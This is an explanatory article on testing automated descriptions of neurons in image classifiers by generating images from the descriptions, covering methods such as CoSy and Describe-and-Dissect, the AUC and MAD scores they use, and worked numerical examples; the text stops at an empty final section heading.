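# Scoring neuron descriptions with images generated from them

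## What a neuron description claims and why it needs a test

Neuron descriptions are short texts, such as "polka dots", that researchers attach to single units inside an image-recognition network to say what each unit responds to. Automated methods produce these descriptions for whole layers at a time, and researchers use them to audit and edit networks. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) used them to look for face-sensitive neurons in models trained on photographs with blurred faces. They also used them to find neurons that responded to written text in images, and deleted those neurons because the text happened to appear with certain classes. Wrong descriptions would lead researchers to inspect or delete the wrong neurons. Since 2024, researchers have had a new way to test descriptions. They use a text-to-image model to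 generate images of what a description names, then check whether the neuron responds to them.

### Neurons, activations and pooling

A vision model receives an image as a grid of numbers, usually three colour values per pixel, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those it receives. In a classifier, the last layer outputs one score per class. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, so a classifier trained on it outputs 1,000 scores.

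Many of the layers in between are convolutional. A convolutional layer has a set of small filters, each of which slides across the layer's input and produces one number at every position. The number is high where the local patch matches the pattern the filter learned in training. The grid of these numbers is called an activation map, and a filter together with its map is called a channel. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) follows the custom of the field and calls the whole channel a neuron. Other layers, including the output layer, produce a single number per neuron instead of a map.

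To compare a neuron's response across thousands of images, researchers need one number per image. They get it by pooling the map. The usual choice is the average: for a map $A(x)$ of width $w$ and height $h$ on image $x$, the activation is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{w\,h}\sum_{i=1}^{w}\sum_{j=1}^{h} A_{ij}(x).$$

The alternative, max pooling, takes the largest value in the map. If a dotted scarf covers 10 of the 49 positions in a 7 × 7 map, with a value of 5 at each of those and 0 elsewhere, average pooling gives about 1.0 and max pooling gives 5. If dotted fabric fills the whole frame, both give 5. An average-pooled neuron therefore responds to how much of the image a pattern covers as well as to its presence. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) allows both forms and uses the average by default. After pooling, a neuron is a function from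 images to numbers, whatever the architecture around it.

### What the text commits its author to

To label a neuron "polka dots" is to predict that images showing polka dots will activate it strongly and that images without them will not.

Either half of the claim can be false while the other is true. Hernandez and colleagues describe a neuron in a scene classifier that activates on grass near animals but not on grass without animals nearby. The label "grass" would fit all of the neuron's top-ranked images, yet most pictures of lawns would not activate it. Conversely, a neuron labeled "polka dots" might activate on any repeated round shape, including coins and bubbles. Polka dots would reliably activate it, but the label would omit most of what it responds to.

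Plausible labels for the same neuron can also disagree. For one neuron in a middle layer of a scene classifier, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) gave the automated label "crosswalk", while a human annotator had written "horizontal lines". Both labels fit a street with a zebra crossing, but only "horizontal lines" fits a window blind. To find out which label is right, someone has to check the neuron's activation on images like the window blind.

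### Five ways of producing a description

All five methods discussed here start by recording the neuron's activations on natural images, called probing images. They differ in what they then maximise and in the texts they can produce.

Network Dissection is the oldest, and it works by comparing the places where a neuron is active with regions that people have marked. Bau and colleagues assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them drawn pixel by pixel. For neuron $k$ they set a threshold that only the top 0.5% of its activation values exceed, enlarge each activation map to the size of the image, and keep the area above the threshold as a mask $M_k$. They then compare this mask with the human mask $L_c$ for each concept $c$, summing over images:

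$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The concept with the largest overlap becomes the neuron's label, and Bau and colleagues count the neuron as a detector for that concept if the overlap exceeds 0.04. The label is always one of Broden's 1,197 concepts, each an English word. Bau and colleagues point out that a neuron that responds to something outside that list cannot get a correct label.

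INVERT, the method of Bykov and colleagues, needs only images with class labels, not masks. It looks for the label with the highest AUC, which is the share of image pairs, one with the concept and one without, in which the image with the concept activates the neuron more. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. INVERT can return a single label or a formula built with AND, OR and NOT, such as "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck". It finds these formulas by keeping a few of the best candidates and extending them one concept at a time. On ImageNet, its vocabulary consists of the 1,000 class names plus 473 broader categories. The AUC doesn't account for how many images a concept covers, so a narrow class can score higher than a broad one that describes more of the neuron's behaviour. INVERT therefore lets the user set a minimum share of images that a label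 must cover.

With MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues left fixed vocabularies behind. They showed crowd workers the most strongly activating image regions for about 20,000 neurons from seven models, and asked three people per neuron to write what the regions had in common. On these annotations they trained two models. The first estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would give description $d$ for the set of regions $E$ (15 images per neuron), and the second estimates $p(d)$, the probability of that description for any neuron at all. MILAN searches for the text that maximises

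$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d), \qquad \lambda = 0.2.$$

The second term penalises phrases that would suit almost any neuron. The output is a free-form phrase, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects".

CLIP-Dissect and FALCON avoid the human annotations by relying on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into vectors. CLIP is trained to move each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions, so the similarity of two vectors measures how well a text fits an image. CLIP-Dissect computes this similarity for every probing image and every word on a list, then picks the single word whose similarities across the images best match the neuron's activations. Its matching rule, SoftWPMI, resembles MILAN's objective. A word scores higher if it fits the images that activate the neuron strongly, with each image weighted by how likely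 it is to belong to that group, and scores lower if it is probable in general. The default list contains the 20,000 most common English words, but the user can supply a different one.

FALCON (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023, *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*) describes a neuron with words taken from captions. It takes the images that strongly activate the neuron and crops each to the region that a gradient-based heat map marks as responsible. It then uses CLIP to find the five captions that best fit each crop in LAION-400m, a very large set of captioned web images. To score a word, FALCON takes the similarity between each crop and the best-fitting caption that contains the word, then averages over the crops. It removes any high-scoring word that also turns up for images that resemble the first group in every other respect but leave the neuron inactive.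 In one example, this removes "dog" and "white" and leaves "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". FALCON produces these small sets of words only for neurons with more than ten strongly activating images.

### Why these texts are hard to check

Comparing the methods requires a test separate from their five objectives. Each method would score best on the quantity it maximises, and some of the objectives, such as mask overlap and log-probability, are on different scales. The papers that introduced the methods included tests, but each paper used its own.

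| Method | Neurons in the main test | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Convolutional neurons of a scene classifier | Yes/no verdicts of crowd workers on whether the label describes most of the strongly activating patches |
| MILAN | Annotated neurons kept out of training | The human annotations, by an automatic measure of text similarity |
| CLIP-Dissect | Output neurons | The class names, by similarity of text vectors and by exact match |
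| FALCON | Neurons that pass its own filters | Crowd workers' judgements, given strongly and weakly activating images |
| INVERT | Output neurons of classifiers and segmentation models | The class names, by exact match |

The right description of an output neuron is known, because training ties each one to a class. There is no such answer for hidden neurons, which are the ones people want described. Human annotators can judge descriptions of hidden neurons, but Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) object in *CoSy* that annotators usually see only the most strongly activating images. Their agreement then shows only that a description fits those images, so they could also accept "grass" for the neuron that responds only when an animal is nearby.

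A more direct check would be to gather photographs of whatever the description names and measure the neuron's activation on them. This is easy for Network Dissection and INVERT, because every label they can return comes from an image collection that already contains examples. It is mostly difficult for the other three methods. CLIP-Dissect's default list is about seventeen times as long as Broden's list of concepts, and there is no labelled collection for a description like "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". Photographs could be collected by hand for a few phrases, but a full comparison would need far more. The last hidden layer of ResNet-18, a small and widely used classifier, has 512 neurons, so testing one description from each of five methods with 50 photographs per description would take 128,000 photographs for that layer.

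Existing labelled images have a further weakness if the method already used them to produce its description. Suppose nearly all the polka dots in the probing images are on dresses. A neuron for dresses and a neuron for dots would then activate on many of the same pictures, and testing on those pictures again could hardly separate the two. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* that they make new images because these help to distinguish a neuron that detects a concept from one that merely follows a correlation in the probing data.

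### Making the missing images

Text-to-image models can supply pictures for almost any phrase. Most work on neuron descriptions uses latent diffusion models, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* and on which Stable Diffusion is based. During training, an encoder compresses each image into a smaller grid of numbers, the training procedure adds a random amount of noise to the grid, and a network learns to predict the noise so that it can be subtracted. A text encoder turns the caption into vectors, which the network uses at several layers through cross-attention, a mechanism that lets each part of the image draw on the relevant words. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure random noise, removes a little at a time guided by the prompt, and decodes the cleaned grid into pixels (*What the DAAM*, 2022).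 Different starting noise produces a different picture, so fifty runs of the prompt "polka dots" can yield a scarf, a mug, a wall and many other dotted things. Kopf and colleagues mainly use SDXL, a larger successor to the first Stable Diffusion models that adds a second text encoder (Podell, English and colleagues, *SDXL*, 2023).

This leads to a generate-and-score test. An image generator takes the description as its prompt, and the vision model processes the resulting images. The test then compares the neuron's activations on those images with its activations on control images, which are ordinary photographs chosen without regard to the description. If the neuron labelled "polka dots" averages 3.1 on fifty generated images of polka dots and 0.4 on the controls, the label passes. If a rival method had called the same neuron "buttons", and generated images of buttons averaged only 0.5, that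 label would have scored barely above the controls. CoSy turns this comparison into a score for ranking labelling methods, and Bai and colleagues use generated images within a labelling method to choose between candidate descriptions.

Generate-and-score mainly tests the first half of the prediction. "Grass" would probably fail for the neuron that needs an animal nearby, because many of the generated lawns would be empty. "Polka dots" would pass for the neuron that responds to repeated round shapes, because the generated images need not include the coins or bubbles that also activate it. A low score may mean that the description is wrong or that the text-to-image model drew it badly. Kopf and colleagues give "white objects" as an example of an abstract phrase that the model can draw badly.

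## How CoSy scores a description with generated images

CoSy, short for Concept Synthesis, uses the generate-and-score test to give a numerical score to one description of one neuron. Kopf and colleagues presented it in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and published the code. CoSy needs only the description's text and access to the neuron's activations, so it can score a word from CLIP-Dissect, a phrase from MILAN or a researcher's own guess in the same way.

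### From a text to two lists of activations

CoSy first turns the description into a prompt. For models trained on ImageNet, Kopf and colleagues put "realistic photo of a close up of" before a description such as "polka dots". SDXL then generates 50 images from the prompt.

Next, the vision model processes the 50 generated images and a much larger set of control images. As controls, Kopf and colleagues use the validation set of the dataset the model was trained on, which for ImageNet contains 50,000 photographs, 50 from each class. In their main comparison, the labelling methods use 50,000 training images, not the control images, to write the descriptions. If the neuron is a convolutional channel, average pooling reduces each activation map to one number.

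This leaves two lists of activations, 50 for the generated images and 50,000 for the controls. The last step computes the score by comparing these lists and uses nothing else about the images, so a garbled picture counts as much as a good one.

### What AUC and MAD reward

Kopf and colleagues compare the lists in two ways. Let $a_1,\dots,a_n$ be the activations on the control images and $b_1,\dots,b_m$ the activations on the generated images. The first score is the AUC:

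$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n\,m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[a_i < b_j].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The formula pairs every generated image with every control image and gives the share of pairs in which the generated image has the higher activation. An AUC of 0.9 therefore means that, on average, a generated image has a higher activation than 90% of the control images. INVERT maximises the same quantity, but on labelled photographs.

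The AUC rewards consistency. One of 50 generated images can add at most 0.02 to the score, however strongly it activates the neuron.

The second score is the mean activation difference, or MAD:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar b - \bar a}{s_a},$$

where $\bar b$ and $\bar a$ are the two means and $s_a$ is the standard deviation of the control activations. A MAD of 2 means that the average activation on generated images lies two control standard deviations above the average on controls. The score has no upper limit, and it is negative if the generated images activate the neuron less than the controls do. It rewards strength, and a few very high activations can make up for many low ones.

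An earlier version of the paper defined MAD without the division, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. The change matters most between models, whose activations can be on quite different scales. With correct class names as descriptions, the plain difference averaged 8.98 for GoogLeNet, a convolutional classifier, and 7.55 for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. With the division, the averages were 7.74 and 13.12. (The later test also used more neurons, which may explain some of the change, but probably not a reversal of this size.)

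### A worked example

Suppose a neuron has activations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.5 on five control images. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.57. One labelling method proposes description A, another proposes description B, and SDXL makes three images from each description.

| Description | Activations on generated images | Mean | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.70 | 12/15 = 0.80 | 0.20/0.57 = 0.35 |
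| B | 0.05, 0.05, 3.0 | 1.03 | 5/15 = 0.33 | 0.53/0.57 = 0.94 |

Each image from A beats four of the five controls and loses to the one at 1.5, which makes 12 wins in 15 pairs. Two of the images from B lose to every control and the third beats all five, which makes 5 wins in 15. The AUC therefore puts A well ahead and B below chance, while the MAD of B is almost three times that of A. (The standard deviation here divides by $n-1$. Dividing by $n$ gives MADs of 0.39 and 1.05, and with 50,000 controls the choice makes no visible difference.)

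The scores disagree because of a single image. If its activation were 1.6 instead of 3.0, it would still be higher than every control activation, so B's AUC would stay at 0.33. But B's mean would fall to 0.57 and its MAD to 0.12, which is below A's MAD.

Which score is right depends on what the images show. Suppose the neuron responds to polka dots and B is "dresses". If two of the generated dresses are plain and one has dots, B is a poor description, as the low AUC indicates. But B might instead be "polka dots", a correct description, and SDXL might have failed to draw dots in two of the images. The activations are the same in both cases, so someone has to look at the images to tell them apart.

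### Saturation, spread and ties

The AUC reaches its maximum of 1 when every generated image activates the neuron more than every control does. With the five controls above, a description whose images give activations of 2, 3 and 4 and one whose images give 20, 30 and 40 both have an AUC of 1, but their MADs are 4.4 and 52.

When the AUC is already high, it rises very little even if the MAD rises a lot. If both lists followed bell curves of equal width, the AUC would equal $\Phi(\mathrm{MAD}/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A MAD of 1 would then correspond to an AUC of 0.76, a MAD of 2 to 0.92, a MAD of 3 to 0.98 and a MAD of 5 to 0.9998. Real activations are usually more lopsided than this, but the pattern is similar. When Kopf and colleagues scored six correct class names on the output neurons of ResNet-18, five had an AUC above 0.999.

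Saturation is a particular problem for a search, which has to distinguish between good descriptions. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) describe a method in which a language model repeatedly proposes descriptions and a text-to-image model draws them. They report that the AUC "frequently saturates" and guide the search by the plain mean activation on generated images instead. For a single neuron, this ranks descriptions in the same order as MAD would, because the control mean and standard deviation are the same for every candidate.

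Those two control quantities do vary between neurons, and MAD is sensitive to them. In the worked example, removing the control image with an activation of 1.5 lowers the standard deviation from 0.57 to 0.13. The MAD of A rises from 0.35 to 3.5, even though the description and its images are the same. The AUC of A also rises, from 0.80 to 1, while the AUC of B stays at 0.33.

An outlier like this is likely to be a photograph of what the neuron responds to, since the validation set contains every class on which the model was trained. Kopf and colleagues repeated their test of correct class names with photographs of the named class removed from the controls. The average MAD rose from 7.74 to 8.01 for GoogLeNet and from 13.12 to 14.7 for ViT-B/16. Most of the increase comes from the effect of those photographs on the standard deviation of the controls. If the 50 photographs of the class lie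 14.7 standard deviations above the other controls, they add about $0.001 \times 14.7^2 = 0.22$ to a variance of 1, because they make up a thousandth of the set. This raises the standard deviation by 10%, which lowers a MAD of 14.7 to 13.3.

The effect is much larger for a common concept. If a neuron for "sky" gives one fixed activation on any image with sky and zero on the rest, and a tenth of the controls show sky, a perfect description would have a MAD of 3 and, counting ties as half, an AUC of 0.95. A perfect description of a neuron for one dog breed could have a MAD above 30, because fewer controls would show that breed. A difference in MAD between two neurons can therefore reflect how common their concepts are among the controls rather than how good the descriptions are.

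Ties in activation matter because the AUC formula uses a strict inequality, so a tie counts as a loss for the generated image. An average-pooled channel rarely produces ties, since one active position in the map lifts the average above zero. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a large set of directions, called features. Only a few features are active for any one input, so SAE features produce many ties at zero. For its tests on CLIP, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selects features that are active less than 0.1% of the time.

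Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on 50 of the 50,000 controls and 0 on the rest. Of 50 images generated from its description, 20 have an activation of 1 and 30 have an activation of 0. The generated images activate the feature 400 times as often as the controls do, which is strong evidence for the description. But the 30 zeros tie with almost every control, and ties count for nothing, so the AUC is 0.40, apparently worse than chance. If ties counted as half a win, it would be 0.70. The description's MAD is 12.6.

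For features like this, the AUC as printed is close to the share of generated images that activate the feature at all, and 0.5 no longer corresponds to chance. A description whose images never activate the feature has an AUC of 0, or about 0.5 if ties count as half. Many standard statistics programs count ties this way, so two people could report quite different AUCs for the same activations. If the feature is zero on every control image, the standard deviation is zero and MAD is undefined.

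### What the user has to choose

Neither formula specifies the control set, the prompt, the text-to-image model, the number of images or the pooling rule, and each of these can change the score.

The choice of control images determines how hard the test is. Suppose a neuron in a scene classifier responds to kitchens. If the controls are mostly photographs of single objects, generated images of an office might activate the neuron more strongly than nearly all of them, giving "office" a high AUC. Controls that include offices, dining rooms and laundries would expose the mistake. Kopf and colleagues match the controls to the model, using ImageNet photographs for ImageNet models and the validation images of Places365, a collection of scene photographs, for models trained on that collection. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) proposes a newer labelling method and also uses the AUC, but draws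 its random controls from a background collection that doesn't depend on the label.

The prompt affects how much of the frame the concept fills, which in turn affects the average-pooled activation. A close-up fills most of the frame but removes the surroundings. For scene models, Kopf and colleagues therefore omit the close-up wording and use "photo of" followed by the description, which made the generated images more similar to real photographs of scenes. They chose both prompts by how similar the generated images were to real ones, and did not measure how much the prompt affects AUC or MAD.

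Close-ups also make the images more alike. Kopf and colleagues measured this with the cosine similarity of image vectors, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. For SDXL images of the same ImageNet class, the average similarity was 0.89 with the close-up prompt and 0.84 with "photo of". Fifty similar images test a description less broadly than fifty varied ones. Zaigrajew and colleagues add variety by changing the camera angle and lighting in the prompt.

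The choice of text-to-image model matters partly because a vision model may respond differently to a generated image than to a photograph of the same thing. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) pairs real photographs with generated counterparts and looks for neurons whose activation drops on the generated ones. In a test with Stable Diffusion and a ResNet50V2 classifier, activation dropped for 38 of 64 neurons when the generator worked from text, and for 37 of 64 when it was guided by the structure of the original image, so differences in layout are probably not the main cause. A correct description of such a neuron would score too low. Kopf and colleagues found a small shift in the opposite direction for output neurons, so no single correction would suit every neuron. Comparing two descriptions of the same neuron is safer than comparing two neurons, because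 the shift should affect both descriptions to a similar degree.

The other problem arises when a labelling method itself uses a text-to-image model. LINE normally searches with SDXL, the model that CoSy uses for scoring. When Zaigrajew and colleagues searched with another generator, FLUX.1, LINE's CoSy scores dropped but stayed above those of the rival methods. The two versions of LINE did about equally well on a test without generated images. Part of LINE's usual CoSy score therefore seems to come from searching and scoring with the same generator. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT don't use a generator, so they can't benefit in this way.

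The same text-to-image model can produce different images depending on its settings. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* keeps three of these settings fixed: the number of denoising steps, the random seeds that determine the starting noise, and the guidance scale, which controls how closely the image follows the prompt.

The sampling error of the AUC depends on the number of generated images. With a large control set, the AUC is an average of $m$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each generated image. If the average is 0.8, the standard deviation of these numbers is at most 0.4. With 50 images, the standard error of the AUC is then at most $0.4/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.06. With the five images per candidate that LINE uses during its search, it is at most about 0.18. A difference of 0.03 between two descriptions of one neuron can therefore be due to chance. Averaging over many neurons reduces the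 error.

Kopf and colleagues also ran SDXL with ten different seeds on the six class names mentioned above. The standard deviation of the AUC across seeds was below 0.004 for every class. This is only partly reassuring, because all six classes had an average AUC above 0.99, where the score has almost no room to vary. Seeds could matter much more for a description with an AUC of 0.7.

The pooling method determines what counts as a strong response to an image. Kopf and colleagues use average pooling throughout. Max pooling might help descriptions of small objects, but it would also raise the control activations, since one matching patch anywhere in a photograph would be enough to produce a strong response. AUC or MAD could therefore rise or fall.

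Neither kind of pooling helps if the generator draws a pattern at the wrong angle. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) addresses this problem in a generate-and-score test for neurons in the monkey visual system, using a computer model that predicts each neuron's response. Some of these neurons respond only to edges at a particular orientation, and the text-to-image model has no information about which one. The test therefore rotates every generated image through a full circle, applies other geometric changes such as shifts, and keeps the version with the highest predicted response. CoSy uses the generated images unchanged, so "stripes" could get a mediocre score for an early-layer neuron that responds to stripes at one angle, because most of the generated stripes run in other directions. Adding the rotations to CoSy would help with such neurons, but it would also raise the scores of wrong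 descriptions unless the control images went through the same selection.

### What a run costs

Image generation takes most of the computing time. Kopf and colleagues report that three V100 graphics processors needed about 12 minutes to generate 50 images for each of three prompts, or about four minutes per description. Testing 150 descriptions would require 7,500 images and take about ten hours on the same processors.

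Scoring 50 neurons with one description from each of three labelling methods would take about 10 hours. Kopf and colleagues ran a main comparison of this size on each of six models, which would take about 60 hours in total if no images were reused. Testing five methods on all 512 neurons in the last hidden layer of ResNet-18 would take about a week.

Reusing images can reduce these figures. The images depend on the description, not the neuron, so if twenty neurons have the label "dog", the same 50 images can be used for all of them, and for other vision models too. The control images require even less computation, since the vision model only has to process them once to get the activations of every neuron in a layer.

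A faster generator would save more computing time. In LINE, the text-to-image model accounts for 88% of that time, and Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest replacing it with a smaller model or a distilled one, which is trained to imitate a larger model using less computation. In CoSy, changing the generator would also change the test. The new scores would not be directly comparable with published scores that rely on SDXL, and researchers would have to score the older descriptions again.

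## Using generated images to choose or search for a description

CoSy scores a description after a labelling method has chosen it. A labelling method can also use generated images before it settles on a description. Describe-and-Dissect (Bai and colleagues) uses them to choose among five candidates. LINE uses a neuron's activations on generated images to guide a search for new descriptions.

### How Describe-and-Dissect writes its candidates

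Describe-and-Dissect starts from the probing images that activate a neuron most strongly. In the main experiments, these come from the ImageNet validation set and Broden. To find the regions responsible for the activation, it uses Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that best splits an activation map into high and low groups, and then draws a box around each region above the threshold. It crops the images to the largest boxes, skipping any that overlap too much with a box already taken. (Bai and colleagues give the overlap limit as 4, but their overlap measure can't exceed 1, so this is probably a misprint.) It then adds the crops to the full photographs and selects the images with the highest average-pooled activation from the combined set.

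Full photographs supply context that the crops remove. For one neuron in an early layer of ResNet-50, the crops showed only blue, while the full photographs suggested something "aquatic". Bai and colleagues count this as an improvement. But a neuron in an early layer might respond to blue alone, and the photographs might show water only because so many blue photographs are of the sea. Generated images could help settle this, because a text-to-image model can draw blue walls and blue cars as easily as blue water.

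BLIP, an image-captioning model, then describes each selected image. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, shortens the captions and looks for what most of them have in common. Its prompt includes two worked examples. In one, the captions include a red tractor, a red ottoman and a red dress, and the correct answer is "red-themed scenes". GPT-3.5 Turbo then produces five candidate labels, each one to five words long.

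The summary matters because each caption describes only one image. In one of the paper's examples, a neuron that responds to the colour orange would have been labelled "pile of oranges" without the summary. But GPT-3.5 Turbo receives only the captions, so a property that BLIP leaves out can't reach the candidates. Bai and colleagues expect this to be a problem for purely visual properties such as contrast and spatial arrangement. They also show a neuron that probably responds to animal ears, but its final label omits the ears and wrongly includes "resting".

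### Ranking fifty generated images

Stable Diffusion next makes 10 images from each of the five candidates. The vision model processes all 50, and Describe-and-Dissect ranks them together by the neuron's activation, with rank 1 for the highest. Each candidate gets ten ranks, and a good candidate should have most of the ranks near 1.

Bai and colleagues compare three ways of turning these ranks into a score. Let $N$ be the number of candidates, $Q$ the number of images per candidate, and $r_{j1} < r_{j2} < \dots < r_{jQ}$ the ranks of the images from candidate $j$, from best to worst. The first score, Mean, is the average rank with a minus sign, so that a higher score is better:

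$$S_{\text{Mean}}(j) = -\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q} r_{ji}.$$

The second, TopK Squared, keeps only the best $\beta$ ranks and squares them. The paper uses $\beta = 5$, which is half of each candidate's images:

$$S_{\text{TopK}}(j) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{\beta} r_{ji}^2.$$

The third score, which the method uses by default, combines TopK Squared with a measure of how much the generated images look like the original ones. If $p_j$ is the candidate's place under TopK Squared, from 1 for the best to $N$ for the worst, the score is

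$$S_{\text{comb}}(j) = (N - p_j)\cdot c_j.$$

Here $c_j$ is the average CLIP similarity between the images generated from candidate $j$ and the probing images that activated the neuron most.

A smaller example with three candidates and three images each shows how the scores differ. The table leaves out the minus signs, so lower is better in the third and fourth columns. It uses $\beta = 2$ and made-up CLIP similarities.

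| Candidate | Ranks | Mean rank | Mean squared rank of the best two | CLIP similarity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 9 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 12.5 | 0.7 | 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 |
| C | 6, 7, 8 | 7 | 42.5 | 0.8 | 0 × 0.8 = 0 |

A and B tie on the mean. Two of A's images rank above all the others and the third ranks last, while B's images are all fairly good. A scores better on TopK Squared because the cut-off excludes its ninth-place image. If the score squared all three ranks instead, A would average 28.7 and B would win with a lower average of 16.7.

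Ignoring the worst images keeps a correct description from scoring low when the text-to-image model draws some of its images badly, but it can also raise the score of a wrong description. For a neuron that responds to polka dots, TopK Squared would score "dresses" using only its five best images, which might all happen to have dots. The Mean score would count the plain dresses too.

In the combined score, the last candidate always gets zero, because its place $p_j$ equals $N$. C therefore scores zero even though its images look the most like the original ones. With five candidates the factors are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the runner-up can overtake the leader only if its CLIP similarity is more than a third higher. If the leader has a similarity of 0.6, the runner-up needs more than 0.8. The order of the activations will therefore usually determine which candidate wins. The factors also ignore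 the size of the differences between activations, so the runner-up gets a 3 whether its activation is just below the leader's or far below it.

When the similarity term changes the outcome, it does not always improve it. It favours candidates whose images resemble the probing images, so it can bring back the correlations that the generated images were meant to avoid. For example, if nearly all the dots in the probing images are on dresses, generated dresses will look more like the probing images than generated mugs with dots will.

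### A contest without control images

The Mean score turns out to be CoSy's AUC with a different set of controls. If there are no ties, a candidate's mean rank $\bar r$ determines how often one of its images beats an image from another candidate:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = 1 - \frac{\bar r - (Q+1)/2}{(N-1)\,Q}.$$

In the example, A and B both have an AUC of 0.67 and C has 0.17. With five candidates and ten images each, the 40 images from the other candidates replace CoSy's 50,000 photographs.

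Images generated from competing descriptions can be harder to outscore than ordinary photographs. If "polka dots" and "buttons" are both candidates for a neuron that responds to round shapes, the ranking compares the two directly.

However, the ranking shows only which of the five is best, and it would be the same if every activation were divided by 100. Suppose the images from A, B and C have activations between 0.1 and 0.3, while almost all ordinary photographs have activations above 0.4. CoSy would give all three candidates an AUC near zero, but A would still rank first under TopK Squared and become the neuron's label. The same thing happens when the captions omit what the neuron responds to, as they seem to have done with the animal ears. If every candidate is wrong, the chosen label will be wrong too, and the user couldn't tell from the scores. The simplest remedy is to run the winner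 through CoSy, or at least to compare its ten images with some control images.

One of the paper's experiments may illustrate the problem. Bai and colleagues applied Describe-and-Dissect to a classifier of satellite images and found that "fishing" was the most common concept in its last block, covering 42% of the neurons. When they removed these neurons, the accuracy for each of the ten land-cover classes did not change, and they conclude that the neurons are irrelevant to the task. Another possible explanation is that the neurons are hardly ever active. In that case, the order of the generated images would be close to arbitrary, but the method would still label the neurons.

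The ranking can also help describe polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Bai and colleagues can keep several of the top candidates instead of only the top one, and drop those whose wording is too similar to the first (a CLIP similarity above 0.81). For one neuron that responds to polka dots and metal textures, this added that the textures are mostly black and white. But the method still doesn't test whether the second or third label is good in absolute terms.

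### How much the selection step adds

To measure the effect of selection, Bai and colleagues compared the full method with a version that takes the first of the five candidates. People rated the descriptions from 1 to 5 for 50 random neurons from each of four hidden layers of ResNet-50. Each neuron was rated twice, for 400 ratings in total.

| Layer of ResNet-50 | First candidate | Candidate chosen with generated images |
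|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| 2 | 3.77 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 4.24 |
| 4 | 4.02 | 4.13 |
| All | 3.84 | 3.97 |

The average gain is 0.13 points, but layer 1 shows no gain. Bai and colleagues suggest that neurons in layer 1 detect a narrower range of simple things, so the five candidates are too alike for the choice to matter. In later layers, selection sometimes replaced a vague label with a specific one. For example, it changed the label of one neuron in layer 2 from "Visual Elements" to "colorful festive settings".

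The paper gives no margin of error for these figures. The error bars in its larger crowdsourced study suggest that individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.9. If each version received 400 independent ratings, the standard error of the difference is about 0.06 and the gain is two standard errors. If 400 is the total for both versions, the standard error is 0.09 and the gain is about one and a half standard errors. The comparison could be somewhat more precise than this because both versions describe the same neurons. The selection step probably helps, but the experiment is too small to determine by how much.

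The human ratings may also understate the benefit. If the raters saw only strongly activating images, as in the larger study, they could not tell whether "dresses" or "polka dots" better described a neuron whose top images all show dotted dresses.

A second experiment compared the three scoring functions. It again used 50 neurons from each of the four layers, with two ratings per neuron, this time from volunteers who did not know which version had produced which description. After excluding neurons that the raters considered uninterpretable, Bai and colleagues had 276 evaluations. The average rating was 3.95 for Mean, 3.91 for TopK Squared and 3.93 for the combined score. With a standard deviation of 0.9, each average has a standard error of about 0.05, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The ranking also varied by layer. Mean did best in layer 1, with 3.95 against 3.73 and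 3.77, and worst in layer 3, with 4.14 against 4.23 and 4.28.

Bai and colleagues introduced the more complicated scores because a few outliers can distort a mean. This is a serious problem for raw activations, as with MAD, but less so for ranks. An image can't rank below 50 however low its activation, so one bad image can raise a candidate's mean rank by at most 4.9. On this evidence, the plain mean would work just as well as the default.

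The language model that writes the candidates may matter more than the formula that chooses among them. When Bai and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo on 26 output neurons, the similarity between the descriptions and the correct class names rose from 0.14 to 0.45 with GPT-4 Turbo and to 0.47 with LLaMA2. The experiment probably exaggerates how much a better language model helps, because GPT-3.5 Turbo had averaged 0.46 on all 1,000 output neurons of the same network and must have done unusually badly on these 26.

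Captions seem to matter less for output neurons. Replacing BLIP's captions with a single word per image, chosen by CLIP from a list of 20,000, lowered the similarity on all 1,000 neurons only from 0.46 to 0.45. Bai and colleagues found single words too limiting in hidden layers, but they support this with examples rather than scores.

The whole method takes an average of 38.8 seconds per neuron on one V100 graphics processor. At that rate, the 512 neurons in the last hidden layer of ResNet-18 would take about five and a half hours. Users can skip the selection step to save time. Bai and colleagues also suggest combining the selection step with another labelling method, for example to choose among the best few words from CLIP-Dissect, but they do not test this.

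### A search guided by activations

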